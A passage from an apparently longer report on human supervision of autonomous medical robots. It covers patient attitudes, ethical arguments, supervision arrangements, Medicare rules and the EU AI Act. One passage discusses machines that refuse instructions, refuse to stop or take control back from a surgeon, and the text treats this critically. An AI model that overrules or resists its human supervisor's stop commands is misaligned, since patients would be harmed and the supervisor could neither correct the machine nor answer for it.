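A better survey would describe the same robot and operation to everyone, but randomly assign them to versions in which the surgeon approves each step, watches from the bedside with a stop button, watches by video, or is absent. Differences between the groups' answers would then be due to the supervision. Adding a waiting time or complication rate to each version would show how much extra waiting or risk people would accept in return for supervision.

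Blood drawing may soon provide better evidence of patients' preferences than questionnaires do, because patients would be making a real choice about a blood test they need. Van Holten and the manufacturer both expect patients to choose between a person and a machine when they arrive. A hospital could record those choices, and could vary whether a phlebotomist sits beside the robot or at a desk across the room.

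## Why people want a human supervisor

Patients who insist on a surgeon in the room may want different things from that surgeon. Some of the Nashville patients in the study by Wu and colleagues wanted someone who could step in if the robot went wrong, and a stop button helps with that. Others talked about surprises during the operation, their right to know "who or what is operating", or the warmth of a particular surgeon, which a stop button can't provide.

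Ethicists discuss many of the same reasons. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 publications from 2000 to 2022. It excluded work on purely hypothetical machines, so most of this literature concerns robots that surgeons steer, and its arguments need some adapting to apply to a robot that acts by itself. Writing the reasons out as premises helps with that, because it shows what a supervisor would have to be able to do.

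### Catching the robot's errors

One woman in Nashville feared a glitch "that might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". Her worry belongs to the most familiar argument for supervision:

1. The robot will sometimes do something that would injure the patient.
2. A person who is watching would notice in time to prevent the injury or limit it.
3. That person could stop the robot and safely finish or repair the work.
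4. The watcher would prevent more harm than they cause by stepping in when nothing is wrong.

Therefore, a person should watch the robot.

For this to hold, the supervisor must notice the error, have time to act, and have the skill to take over. Ethicists ask for much the same. Haltaufderheide and colleagues say surgeons have a duty to be able and ready to take full control when a robot malfunctions. Another woman in Nashville raised the question of skill. If the robot had done everything up to the moment it failed, she asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?"

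How demanding supervision is depends on the procedure. During a gallbladder removal, the patient is anaesthetised, so the surgeon has to notice any problem. It is probably too late to react once the scissors start to close, so the surgeon has to spot misplaced clips before then, and be able to control the bleeding if the warning comes too late.

An awake adult having blood drawn by a robot catches many of its errors herself. She can say that the needle hurts and, in the worst case, pull her arm away, though that may cause a bruise or worse. The supervisor mainly needs to know how to take out a needle and deal with someone who faints. Neither of them will feel it if the machine mislabels the tube, but a colleague can check the label without watching the needle.

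When a frail patient starts to fall from a lifting robot, a nurse cannot prevent the fall by pressing the stop button, because a person who falls from one metre reaches the floor in less than half a second. Checking the sling before the lift would probably prevent more injuries than watching the lift.

The kind of error people fear also matters. *Knowledge, Attitude, Awareness, and Future Expectations of Robotic Surgery in Patients* reports that half of 304 patients at surgical clinics worried about a malfunction causing internal damage, and nearly a third worried that the robot would perform the wrong procedure. Anyone who has read the patient's notes could stop the wrong procedure before it starts, but repairing internal damage takes a surgeon.

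### Judging what nobody planned for

A robot can work exactly as its makers intended and still do the wrong thing, because they never imagined the situation it is in. A surgeon removing a gallbladder may find scar tissue so dense that nobody can tell one duct from another, or a growth that no scan had shown. The argument for having a person there is then about choosing well:

1. Situations arise in treatment that nobody foresaw, or in which the right choice depends on what this particular patient would want.
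2. In such situations, a clinician is more likely than the robot to choose well.
3. The clinician gets to choose while the alternatives are still open.

Therefore, a clinician should have a say when such situations arise.

The argument requires points at which the clinician can make a real decision, so either the robot must pause or events must move slowly enough for the clinician to understand them and do something else. A pause alone is not enough. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report a warning from the philosopher John Sullins that the burden of proof may shift to the surgeon who wants to depart from the machine's suggestion. If surgeons have to justify every refusal but never have to justify going along, they have little real choice even when the robot pauses.

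In a blood draw, nearly all of the judgement is needed before the needle goes in. The patient may faint easily, or may have had surgery that makes one arm a bad choice. Staff would learn most of this by asking at check-in. The lifting robot needs someone who knows the patient. If a woman says her hip hurts much more than yesterday, a nurse may suspect a fracture and leave her in bed, whereas the robot might still lift her, even if it makes no mistake in the lift itself.

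A closely related reason is what *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls uniqueness neglect, the concern that an automated provider will overlook what is particular about one's own case. In the paper's experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted automated care more strongly. The concern disappeared when the care was described as personalised or was for somebody else. The result about other people is a problem for the judgement argument, because machines that were poor at unusual cases would be poor at other people's unusual cases too. The participants seem to have regarded themselves as exceptions and everybody else as roughly average.

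A larger experiment casts some doubt on uniqueness as the explanation. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 American adults to choose between a specialist doctor and an AI clinic, and randomly varied the clinic's description. Saying that the system would tailor its advice using 36 personal measurements made no significant difference, but saying that a trained counsellor would spend 45 minutes listening to the patient raised the odds of choosing the clinic by about 27%. Perhaps people care more about having someone listen to them than about getting tailored advice.

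### Someone to answer for the harm

Even an excellent robot will injure somebody eventually, and that patient will want to know why. Haltaufderheide and colleagues found wide agreement among ethicists that it must always be possible to assign responsibility. A "responsibility gap" arises when a patient has a moral complaint and there is nobody to whom it can properly be addressed. A supervisor is supposed to close the gap:

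1. When treatment injures a patient, someone owes that patient an explanation, and perhaps an apology and compensation.
2. A robot can't owe anybody anything.
3. A person can fairly answer for an injury only if they had the authority to prevent it.
4. A supervisor with authority over the robot meets that condition.

Therefore, someone with that authority should oversee the robot.

The supervisor's authority has to include refusing to start the robot and stopping it partway, without asking anyone's permission. A hospital could easily get this wrong with a lifting robot by naming the ward nurse as supervisor when she is with another patient and cannot stop the machine. If the robot drops someone, she will take the blame for something she could not have prevented. That seems worse than having no supervisor, because there is still nobody who can stop the robot, but the hospital appears to have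 someone who can.

The argument also gives weaker support for a human supervisor than it appears to, because other people meet the condition too, including the manager who bought the robot and the doctor who recommended it. If a blood draw damaged a nerve, the head of the laboratory could examine the machine's records, explain what happened and change the procedure, even if nobody had supervised the draw. Compensation is even easier to separate from supervision. Edoardo Datteri, whose work the review discusses, distinguishes the person who bears the blame from the party who pays for the damage, and the payer could be a manufacturer or a hospital.

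The case for a person in the room is stronger for gallbladder surgery. The patient is unconscious and can't say afterwards what happened, so an explanation from someone who saw it and could have intervened is very valuable. Patients also choose surgeons partly for their judgement. As one man in Nashville said of other patients, "They want that particular surgeon because of his choices". If the surgeon hands some of those choices to a machine, the patient's consent should cover that, and the patient should know who remains responsible. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, an article on medical chatbots, similarly says that a responsible professional must remain identifiable when advice requires clinical judgement.

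### In the care of a person

Some of what patients ask for has little to do with the robot. One woman remembered that her surgeon and the surgeon's associates had made her feel comfortable and safe, and said that a robot could not do that. Her point can be put as an argument:

1. A patient who is unconscious, in pain or too frail to move can't protect their own interests.
2. Such a patient should be in the care of someone who looks after those interests, and whom the patient has reason to trust.
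3. A robot can't care about anyone, however well it works.

Therefore, a trusted person should stay with the patient.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues connect this idea with the broader ethics of surgery, drawing on work by Laurence McCullough and others. A surgeon has to injure patients to heal them, and patients surrender to this. The surgeon's authority over them is justified only if the surgeon keeps up the skills the role demands and acts as a trustworthy fiduciary, someone who puts the patient's interests first. The review also reports a concern that remote surgery could undermine patients' dignity by turning them into objects to work on.

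Care requires presence and attention, but perhaps no technical control. When a frail man hangs in a lifting robot's sling, half undressed and frightened, an assistant who talks to him and straightens his gown is doing something valuable, even if the robot could never drop him and the assistant has no idea how to stop it. A technician watching the same lift through a camera might catch an error but wouldn't keep the man company. One person may struggle to do both jobs, since watching a monitor closely leaves less attention for the patient.

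For a routine blood draw, most adults need little care of this kind, although someone with a severe fear of needles might need a lot. The gallbladder patient is the hard case, because an unconscious person can't feel anyone's presence. *On the importance of patient acceptance for medical robotic imaging* (Eilers, van Kemenade and colleagues, 2023) treats robotic surgery under anaesthesia as a matter of the population's trust in the statistics. That seems to misdescribe what patients want, since everyone interviewed in Nashville expected the surgeon to be there. It is also doubtful as ethics, because most people would mind learning that the staff had mocked them under anaesthesia, even if the operation had gone perfectly. Still, the ethicists in the review were not especially worried about robots damaging the relationship between surgeon and patient, partly because any distance may last only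 as long as the operation.

A robot can provide some reassurance by itself. Eilers and colleagues had a robot arm move an ultrasound probe towards the necks of 20 volunteers, each of whom had an emergency stop. The robot was silent in one version, while in the other it introduced itself, offered a high five without touching the hand, and asked permission before approaching the neck. Average trust was 3.61 out of 5 for the silent version and 4.43 for the talking version, which 19 of the 20 volunteers scored higher. But the volunteers were healthy, none was older than 33, and the robot kept a safety margin of two centimetres from the neck. Seriously ill patients might find the high five less appealing.

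The article on chatbots reports a distinction between expressing empathy and recognising another person and taking on responsibilities towards them. A scripted robot can do the first. The article also cites nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which people found the same AI-written replies more empathic when they believed a human had written them. So part of the comfort comes from believing that somebody is there, and a robot could create that belief only by deceiving the patient.

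The wish for contact is also partly practical. *Unlocking Patient Resistance to AI in Healthcare*, a study of patients in Tunisia, found that people with a greater need for personal contact resisted medical AI more, and suggests that they value direct contact partly because a professional can deal with problems promptly. Those patients may not separate being cared for from having someone there to catch errors.

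### If the robot alone did better

Suppose a large trial showed that a robot working alone injured fewer patients than the same robot with a surgeon watching. This comparison is a stricter test than comparing the robot with a surgeon who operates by hand, because a robot could outperform every surgeon and still be safer with one watching.

If a robot alone injures patients at rate *r*, and a supervisor prevents a share *c* of those injuries but causes others at rate *i* through needless or clumsy interventions, the injury rate with supervision is *r* − *cr* + *i*. The supervisor therefore reduces injuries only if *cr* is greater than *i*. To take invented numbers, if the robot injures 2 patients in 1,000 and the supervisor prevents half of those injuries, supervision reduces injuries as long as the supervisor injures fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If the robot's injury rate falls to a tenth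 of that and the supervisor still prevents half, the limit drops to 1 in 10,000. A supervisor who clearly made the early robot safer could therefore make the later one more dangerous, even while doing the job just as well.

Such a trial would refute the error-catching argument for the patients and conditions it covered. The judgement argument would be weaker but would still apply, because trials are poor at detecting rare surprises. A complication that never appeared in 1,000 operations could still occur about once in 330. The arguments from answerability and care would be unaffected, since neither assumes that the robot performs badly. A lower risk of injury could still outweigh them, and a patient might reasonably accept a lonelier operation in return.

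The evidence on what people would choose is less clear. Robertson and colleagues first interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, and asked them to imagine that they might have leukaemia. Most said they would see only the oncologist, even though they had been told that the AI laboratory was more accurate. In the later experiment, reading that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%. That would take a group from about 45% choosing the AI to about 55%, so many people still preferred the less accurate human. But the proof was a single sentence in an invented story, and some respondents may not have believed it.

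Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) disputed a similar result from Longoni and colleagues, whose participants compared providers for skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker implantation. Pezzo and Beckstead objected that people had preferred the machine whenever it performed better. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that resistance is one consideration that others can outweigh. When participants chose among providers that varied in type, accuracy (81% to 87%) and price ($20 to $60), type mattered most, accuracy mattered almost as much, and price mattered much less.

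Participants also disagreed widely. Being automated lowered a provider's score by about 30 points on average, but the standard deviation was 52. If these differences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the machine.

*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* describes patients as reluctant even though they knew that AI could match experts. That is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it sounds, because patients lose no accuracy by preferring an equally accurate human. None of these experiments included the most direct test of the wish for supervision, which would be to ask people to choose between a robot alone and the same robot with a supervisor who made it slightly more dangerous.

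### Unfamiliarity, habit and faith in doctors

Some of the demand for a human supervisor will probably fade as robots spread. Critics can put the demand down to people not being used to robots, without granting that there are good reasons for it. In *Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?*, only having used a robot before and finding robots easy to use predicted trust. But people who choose to use robots may have liked them to begin with, and caution towards a machine with no track record is sensible. Familiarity also wouldn't remove every reason for wanting a supervisor, since people are used to surgeons and still want to know who will answer for a mistake.

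Another explanation is status quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement because it exists. Robertson and colleagues found some support for it. The odds of choosing the AI clinic rose by 25% when the family doctor in the story said he had been recommending it to all his patients and that appointments were available. The effect is modest, and a doctor's recommendation is also a reason to think the clinic is good. Habit can also lead people to accept a machine, as it probably has with pacemakers.

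Some findings look like plain distaste for machines. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if the doctor used AI, even if only for administrative work. Neither error-catching nor any of the other reasons explains why software that handles paperwork should make a doctor less empathetic. If people dislike any use of AI, adding a human supervisor may not restore their trust. In two studies with 2,280 participants, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), people rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled "human + AI" than when it was labelled "human".

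Longoni and colleagues, by contrast, found that people no longer resisted AI when a human oversaw its decisions. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes the results of experiments on combining humans and AI as inconsistent. Those experiments mostly concern advice and diagnosis, and a surgeon beside a robot arm may reassure people in a way that a label on written advice doesn't. The idea that supervision makes robots acceptable to people who dislike machines in general is still a guess.

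Shen and colleagues' American survey partly supports the idea that people's attitudes to surgical robots are a response to risks rather than social pressure. In their statistical model, these attitudes varied with people's views on safety, reliability and lost time, while the fear that friends or family would disapprove had no measurable effect. However, the questions about disapproval were among the survey's least consistent, so it barely tested social pressure.

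The strongest objection is that people have too much faith in human performance. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge argue in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and wrongly believe that they understand how doctors decide. Patients also have reason to doubt that surgeons are sufficiently trained. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report that a surgeon typically needs 5 to 20 operations with a robot to become proficient, but a study of 42 American training policies found that hospitals required about three on average before granting initial credentials.

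Some patients would readily accept a robot that does part of the operation on its own. One man in Nashville, whose operation was the fifth or sixth on the day's list, disliked the thought of a worn-out surgeon and said he would have no hesitation about a semi-autonomous robot. Surgeon fatigue is a good reason to let the robot do more of the operating, but a surgeon who is too tired to operate well may also be too tired to supervise the robot.

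## What "supervision" can mean

How much a tired surgeon could still contribute depends on what supervising the robot involves. The surgeon may have to hold down a switch for as long as the cutter turns, or may approve a plan and then stay reachable by phone. Both are supervision, so a patient who asked for it could get either.

Six questions separate most of the arrangements that go by the name:

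1. Where is the supervisor: beside the patient, elsewhere in the building, or at the far end of a video link?
2. How many robots does the supervisor oversee at the same time?
3. Does the supervisor watch continuously, look in at intervals, or respond only to alarms?
4. Does the robot wait for approval, or proceed unless the supervisor stops it?
5. What can the supervisor do: only stop the robot, correct it as well, or take over and finish by hand?
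6. What training does the supervisor need, both in the procedure and in the robot?

Suppose a surgeon oversees one robot as it mills a patient's thigh bone. She approved the plan beforehand, watches the cutter throughout from beside the patient, and can finish the cavity with hand tools. In the same hospital, a pharmacist oversees a dozen robots that carry medicines to the wards. The robots choose their own routes, and he looks at one when an alarm sounds. If one gets stuck, he can halt it and telephone a porter. The hospital could truthfully say that a clinician supervises all thirteen robots, but the two arrangements have little in common except that somebody can stop the robot. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga's European respondents, who strongly favoured "some medical supervision", could have had either in mind.

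The answers also limit one another. A person on a video link can't finish an operation by hand, and a person who can only press stop needs somebody nearby to deal with a half-finished procedure. A hospital that puts a better expert on the video link may improve the sixth answer but worsen the fifth.

### In the loop and on the loop

A supervisor is "in the loop" if the robot waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the robot proceeds unless they stop it. If the supervisor looks away for ten seconds during surgery, a robot that needs their approval will wait, while one that doesn't will keep cutting.

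*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes a general scale of machine autonomy that includes both arrangements. A grammar checker that changes nothing until the writer approves is near the bottom. A warehouse robot that manages stock by itself, but which supervisors can override, is near the top. A surgical robot that stitches a wound on its own but calls the surgeon back for unexpected bleeding falls between them. This last arrangement relies on the robot to recognise that something has gone wrong, so a surgeon who waits for the call won't hear about bleeding that the robot missed.

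"Loop" is a term from control engineering, where a robot measures its position, compares it with the intended one, corrects the error and starts again. Robotic control systems tend to do this between 100 and 1,000 times a second (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, 2021). Even at the lower rate, ten minutes of milling contains 60,000 cycles, and nobody could approve each one. So a person in the loop approves something larger, such as a whole plan, one step or a single cut. With a bone-milling robot, the surgeon is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the milling, and a manufacturer could describe the machine either way. In gallbladder surgery, a surgeon could approve the clipping and cutting once, or approve each of the 17 steps into which Kim and colleagues divided it. "The surgeon is in the loop" therefore means little until someone specifies which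 actions need the surgeon's approval.

What the supervisor watches for also depends on the robot. Battaglia and colleagues distinguish automatic behaviour, in which a robot carries out a rigid predetermined sequence, from autonomous behaviour, in which it changes its plan in response to events. With an automatic robot, the surgeon knows what should happen next, so any departure from the plan is a reason to stop. An autonomous robot is probably harder to supervise, because when it departs from the plan the surgeon has to judge whether it is correcting for tissue that has moved or making a mistake.

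A hold-to-run switch falls between being in the loop and being on the loop. The robot moves only while the surgeon presses the switch. She doesn't choose or approve the individual movements, so in that respect she is on the loop. But the robot's movement depends on her continued consent, and it stops if she faints or walks away. Some industrial robots have a three-position version, which also stops the machine if the operator clenches her hand in alarm.

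The switch shows only that someone is pressing it, and a surgeon can do that while looking elsewhere. It also helps only where stopping is safe. A bone cutter can usually stop without making matters worse, but if scissors stop halfway through a duct, the surgeon has to fix the problem quickly.

A supervisor can stop a robot only if it obeys. Mirsky argues that machines should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler in front of a car. In surgery, a robot that won't move its blade outside a permitted region is easy to defend, but a refusal to stop is much more serious. Mirsky's scale also includes machines that temporarily take control back from a person in situations where they outperform people. A surgeon could hardly answer for a robot that could do that to her, so any account of what the supervisor can do should cover whether the robot can overrule her.

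### How Medicare grades the supervision of people

Doctors have supervised other people for much longer than they have supervised robots, and in the United States the rules are fairly exact because payment depends on them. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for hospital outpatients' diagnostic procedures only if a doctor or another authorised practitioner supervises them at the grade required. The grades appear in eCFR's *Hospital or CAH diagnostic services furnished to outpatients*, part of the online edition of federal regulations:

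- General supervision: the procedure takes place under the practitioner's overall direction and control, but the practitioner need not be present.
- Direct supervision: the practitioner must be immediately available to give help and direction throughout, but need not be in the room.
- Personal supervision: the practitioner must be in the room during the procedure.

These grades mostly specify where the supervisor must be. They don't limit how many procedures one doctor may supervise, and even personal supervision requires the doctor to be in the room but not explicitly to watch. That may be enough when a trained technician does the work, because the technician can notice a problem, pause and ask. Under general supervision, the hospital is also responsible for training the staff and maintaining the equipment. If a hospital applied general supervision to a blood-drawing robot, a doctor would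 direct the service, but nobody would have to be near the needle.

Similar names can also refer to very different grades of supervision. Medicare's "direct" supervision allows the doctor to be in another room and, for many services, to supervise by video. New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Direct personal supervision* (2008), a rule for physical therapy, requires the supervising therapist to be physically present and to direct the work continuously, and rules out supervision by telecommunications. A hospital that promised "direct supervision" of a robot could mean either.

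Medicare's conditions for anaesthesia come closer to answering all six questions. Under eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, one physician may direct up to four anaesthetics at once. The physician must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthesia plan, take part personally in its most demanding stages, check on the patient frequently, stay physically present and available for emergencies, and provide the care needed afterwards. A qualified person must carry out whatever the physician doesn't. The physician must also record in the patient's notes that all this happened.

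"Frequent intervals" is vague, but the rest would make a decent template for robots. One doctor can direct four anaesthetics partly because qualified people do the work when the doctor is elsewhere. A hospital that assigned four robots to one clinician, with nobody beside the robots, would lack much of what makes that ratio safe.

### The critical part of an operation

Surgeons who teach must let trainees operate, which raises much the same problem as letting a robot operate. Medicare's rules concentrate supervision on the dangerous parts of surgery. When a resident, a doctor in specialist training, takes part in an operation, Medicare pays the teaching physician's fee only if that physician is present for "all critical portions" and immediately available for the rest. The physician may be absent while the team opens and closes the surgical field. For a procedure through an endoscope, a camera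 passed into the body, the physician must be present for the entire viewing.

Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a company that handles Medicare claims, defines "present" strictly, as being in the same room as the patient, or in the same curtained area if several patients share the room. "Critical" is looser because the surgeon decides which portions count, according to UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations*. A surgeon with two overlapping operations must be present for the critical portions of both and record this in both reports, and Medicare won't pay for more than two overlapping procedures. An auditor can check the reports for that statement, but would find it much harder to check whether the surgeon defined the critical portions too narrowly.

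The same idea could work for a robot. In gallbladder removal, the critical portion would surely include identifying, clipping and cutting the cystic duct. But a surgeon who left the room would need to know when to come back. A senior resident can call her back in time. Yee and colleagues' robot, which operated on live rabbits, usually misidentified the phase of the operation, so it would have been unreliable at calling her back at the right time.

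The dispute over overlapping surgery shows that a supervision rule can look reasonable to hospitals and outrageous to patients. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) describes how one senior surgeon runs two operating theatres to eliminate the idle time between patients. Junior surgeons start the non-critical work in the second theatre while the senior surgeon completes the critical work in the first. The senior surgeon then moves across. Some patients learned only later that the surgeon they had chosen had been in another room for part of their operation. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston paid more than $33 million in settlements over such scheduling, without accepting liability.

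*Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review, reports that supporters of the practice point to better use of theatres and staff, more patients treated by sought-after surgeons, and the chance for junior surgeons to do advanced work under expert supervision. Critics worry about inexperienced operators, more complications, and a lead surgeon who loses focus while moving between two patients.

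Outcome studies can't easily settle this, because the amount of overlap is a poor guide to what happened during it. One retrospective study related the percentage of overlap to patients' outcomes in 87,000 cases. In a published reply, *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023) pointed out that nobody knew which activities had overlapped, how complex they were, how well trained the people doing them were, or how experienced the lead surgeons were. A senior resident closing a wound and a beginner dissecting near an artery could produce the same percentage. Whatever its result, such a comparison can't show that a surgeon's absence is generally safe or generally dangerous. Studies of robots will have the same weakness if they record how long the surgeon was away but not what the robot was doing at the time.

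Patients don't seem to object to trainees as such. In *Patient Perspectives on the Participation of Neurosurgery Resident Physicians in Their Care*, a survey of 51 patients who had elective operations at a hospital in Palm Springs, California, 92% were comfortable with residents taking part in surgery. But patients can accept a trainee's involvement without agreeing that the senior surgeon may leave, and it isn't clear from these answers how many had expected the surgeon to stay throughout.

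Patients' expectations also depend on what staff tell them, which may be very little. *Informed consent from patients participating in medical education* reports interviews with 210 surgical patients at a university hospital in Jamaica. Only 109 (52%) knew the identity or grade of the person who would operate. This figure comes from one hospital and may not apply elsewhere. Still, patients who don't know who will operate are unlikely to know who will be watching, or from where. The patients in Nashville expected the surgeon to stay in the room while a robot operated, so a hospital that planned anything else would have to tell patients beforehand.

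### Supervision from a distance

Medicare now permanently accepts supervision by video for many services. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the supervising practitioner must be able to see and hear the service in real time and intervene immediately if necessary, so a telephone call isn't enough. The federal rule excludes operations whose fee includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care (global surgery indicators "010" and "090"). A doctor can therefore provide direct supervision of many tests from another town, but not of a major operation.

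When the doctor on the screen supervises a technician, the doctor can intervene by telling the technician what to do. With a robot, the doctor must either instruct somebody beside the machine or send it a command over the network. If nobody is beside it, the doctor can intervene only by sending a command.

Suppose the connection then fails. If the doctor is on the loop, the robot proceeds unless it receives a stop command. No command can reach it, so it keeps going, just as it would if she had chosen not to intervene. If the doctor is in the loop, the robot finishes whatever she last approved and then waits. A hold-to-run switch is better still if the robot needs a continuous signal from it, because losing the signal stops the robot just as lifting the finger does.

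Engineers can give an on-the-loop robot similar protection. The supervisor's station sends a regular signal, and the robot stops if the signal is missing. The signal confirms that the link works, but not that anyone is looking at the screen. A frozen picture may be more dangerous than a blank one, because the doctor could keep watching an image that looks fine but is several seconds old.

Somebody also has to decide what "stop" means for each procedure. A bone cutter should halt and perhaps retract. A blood-drawing robot should take the needle out rather than leave it in the patient's arm while technicians repair the network. In gallbladder surgery there may be no safe default. A robot can pause between two clips, but pausing doesn't stop any bleeding, so someone in the room has to be able to control it.

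A working connection can still be slow. In a made-up example, a tool moves at 10 millimetres a second, and the picture and the stop command each take 0.2 seconds to travel. The tool would go 4 millimetres further than it would with the same surgeon beside it. That may not matter for a ward robot, but it matters a lot next to a duct only a few millimetres wide.

### What people do as the robot does more

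Yang and colleagues, who devised the usual scale of autonomy levels, say that human oversight declines as medical robots become more autonomous. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) disagree in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, arguing that the surgeon actively performs less of the surgery while oversight increases.

Their longer article, *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022), describes the surgeon's role at different levels of automation. At levels 0 and 1, the surgeon carries out the procedure with a robot that steadies or restrains the instrument. At level 2, where they place the da Vinci, the surgeon steers the robot from a console. At levels 3 and 4, the surgeon decides the strategy, then oversees the robot as it carries out parts of the operation. Even above level 4, they expect the surgeon to keep a supervisory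 role and other staff to keep positioning the patient and setting up the machine.

Much of this disagreement is about what "oversight" means. A surgeon who used to steer the instruments and now watches them spends more of her time overseeing but has less control over what happens, so both sides are partly right. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also mix prediction with recommendation when they say oversight is unlikely to decrease if surgery is to remain safe. A hospital under pressure could still give one surgeon two autonomous robots to watch, and each patient would get less oversight than before. An autonomy level roughly describes what the robot waits for, but not where the surgeon stands, how many robots she has, or whether she could finish the operation.

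Setup deserves more attention than it usually gets. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite long-term research that attributes nearly 43% of equipment-related failures in surgery to incorrect configuration and settings. If the patient is in the wrong position or someone has entered the wrong measurements, the robot may follow its plan exactly and still cause an injury. A surgeon who arrives after the robot has started moving has missed the easiest time to catch these errors.

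They propose training surgeons to supervise semi-autonomous robots much as experienced surgeons oversee trainees. The comparison is helpful up to a point. A good trainee hesitates when unsure, can explain what she is about to do, and has a record that the senior surgeon knows. A robot may offer none of these signs, so a surgeon who supervises trainees very well might still misread it.

Existing courses also tend to leave out how to take over from the robot. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that external training usually covers the robot's correct use, but if the robot stalls, the surgeon must immediately take over and complete the operation. The surgeon's inexperience and the time lost in the changeover could then injure a patient whom the robot had not harmed. So the supervisor needs practice in taking over, as well as in performing the operation and using the robot.

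### The six questions applied to three machines

In the table below, the answers for the bone-milling robot describe roughly how surgeons use one now. Those for the blood-drawing robot describe one plausible arrangement, since a hospital could supervise it more or less closely. The last column is a cautious proposal.

| Question | Bone-milling robot | Blood-drawing robot | Hypothetical autonomous gallbladder removal |
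|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the supervisor? | Beside the patient | In the same department, within a few steps | In the operating room, ready to operate |
| How many robots? | One | One, or perhaps three | One |
| How closely do they watch? | Continuously while the cutter runs | At intervals, and whenever the robot or patient signals a problem | Continuously while the robot operates |
| Does the robot wait? | It waits for approval of the plan, then mills unless stopped | It waits for someone to start the draw, then proceeds unless stopped | It waits before each clip and each cut, and otherwise proceeds unless stopped |
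| What can the supervisor do? | Stop the robot and finish with hand tools | Stop it, remove the needle and draw the blood by hand | Stop it, correct it, control bleeding and finish the operation |
| What training do they need? | Orthopaedic surgery, planning and setting up the robot | Drawing blood by hand, handling fainting, clearing the robot's faults | Gallbladder surgery with and without a robot, and regular practice in takeovers |

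## What laws and standards require

No general law in the European Union or the United States covers all six of those questions for medical robots. An EU law explicitly requires human oversight, but it won't apply to medical robots until August 2028, and a separate reform may largely replace it for medical devices before then. In the United States, the FDA decides device by device what a maker may sell and for what use, but it has much less authority over how clinics then use the device.

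### What the maker must build in

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of those systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article's five paragraphs as amended in July 2026.

The first requires the maker to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Because this duty concerns the product's design, a robot could meet it even in a hospital where nobody watches the machine, as long as someone could oversee it effectively.

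Under the second paragraph, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. A maker could probably foresee, for example, that a short-staffed hospital might give one surgeon two robots that were each designed to have their own surgeon.

Under the third paragraph, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The maker can build a measure into the machine, such as a switch the surgeon has to hold down, or specify one for the hospital to carry out, such as keeping a surgeon in the room. So the maker largely writes the supervision requirement for its own robot, and has a commercial reason to keep it light.

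The fourth paragraph lists what the maker must enable the supervisor to do:

- understand what the robot can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the robot, or disregard, override or reverse its output
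- intervene, or halt the robot "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

This list suits software that gives advice better than it suits a surgical robot. The item on automation bias singles out systems that provide information or recommendations. A doctor can reverse a recommendation by ignoring it, but can't reverse a cut. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't make a person immune to it. Some robots might be easier to interpret than others. For example, a surgeon could read the plain-English instructions that Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot produces, but would have only three seconds for each.

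The requirement to halt in a safe state is the most demanding for surgery. There may be no safe state partway through a gallbladder removal, so the robot's maker would have to make it possible for somebody to take over at once. But all five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a maker could argue that a plain stop button is all the technology allows.

The last paragraph of the article covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't specify a number of people for any other use, including medicine.

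The Act's introductory recitals go a little further, though they guide interpretation and impose no duties. Under the recital on oversight, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it can't override, respond to its human operator, and help the supervisor judge "if, when and how to intervene". A robot that could overrule the surgeon's stop command would be hard to reconcile with this recital.

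### What the hospital must do

Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the hospital to use the system according to the maker's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would break the law if it named a ward nurse as supervisor of a lifting robot but didn't allow the nurse to stop it, because the nurse would lack the necessary authority.

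The same article leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff when it carries out the maker's measures. The hospital must assign one supervisor to each robot if the instructions require it, but if they specify only "clinical supervision", it can decide whether a supervisor oversees one robot or six, provided the supervisor still has the support the job needs.

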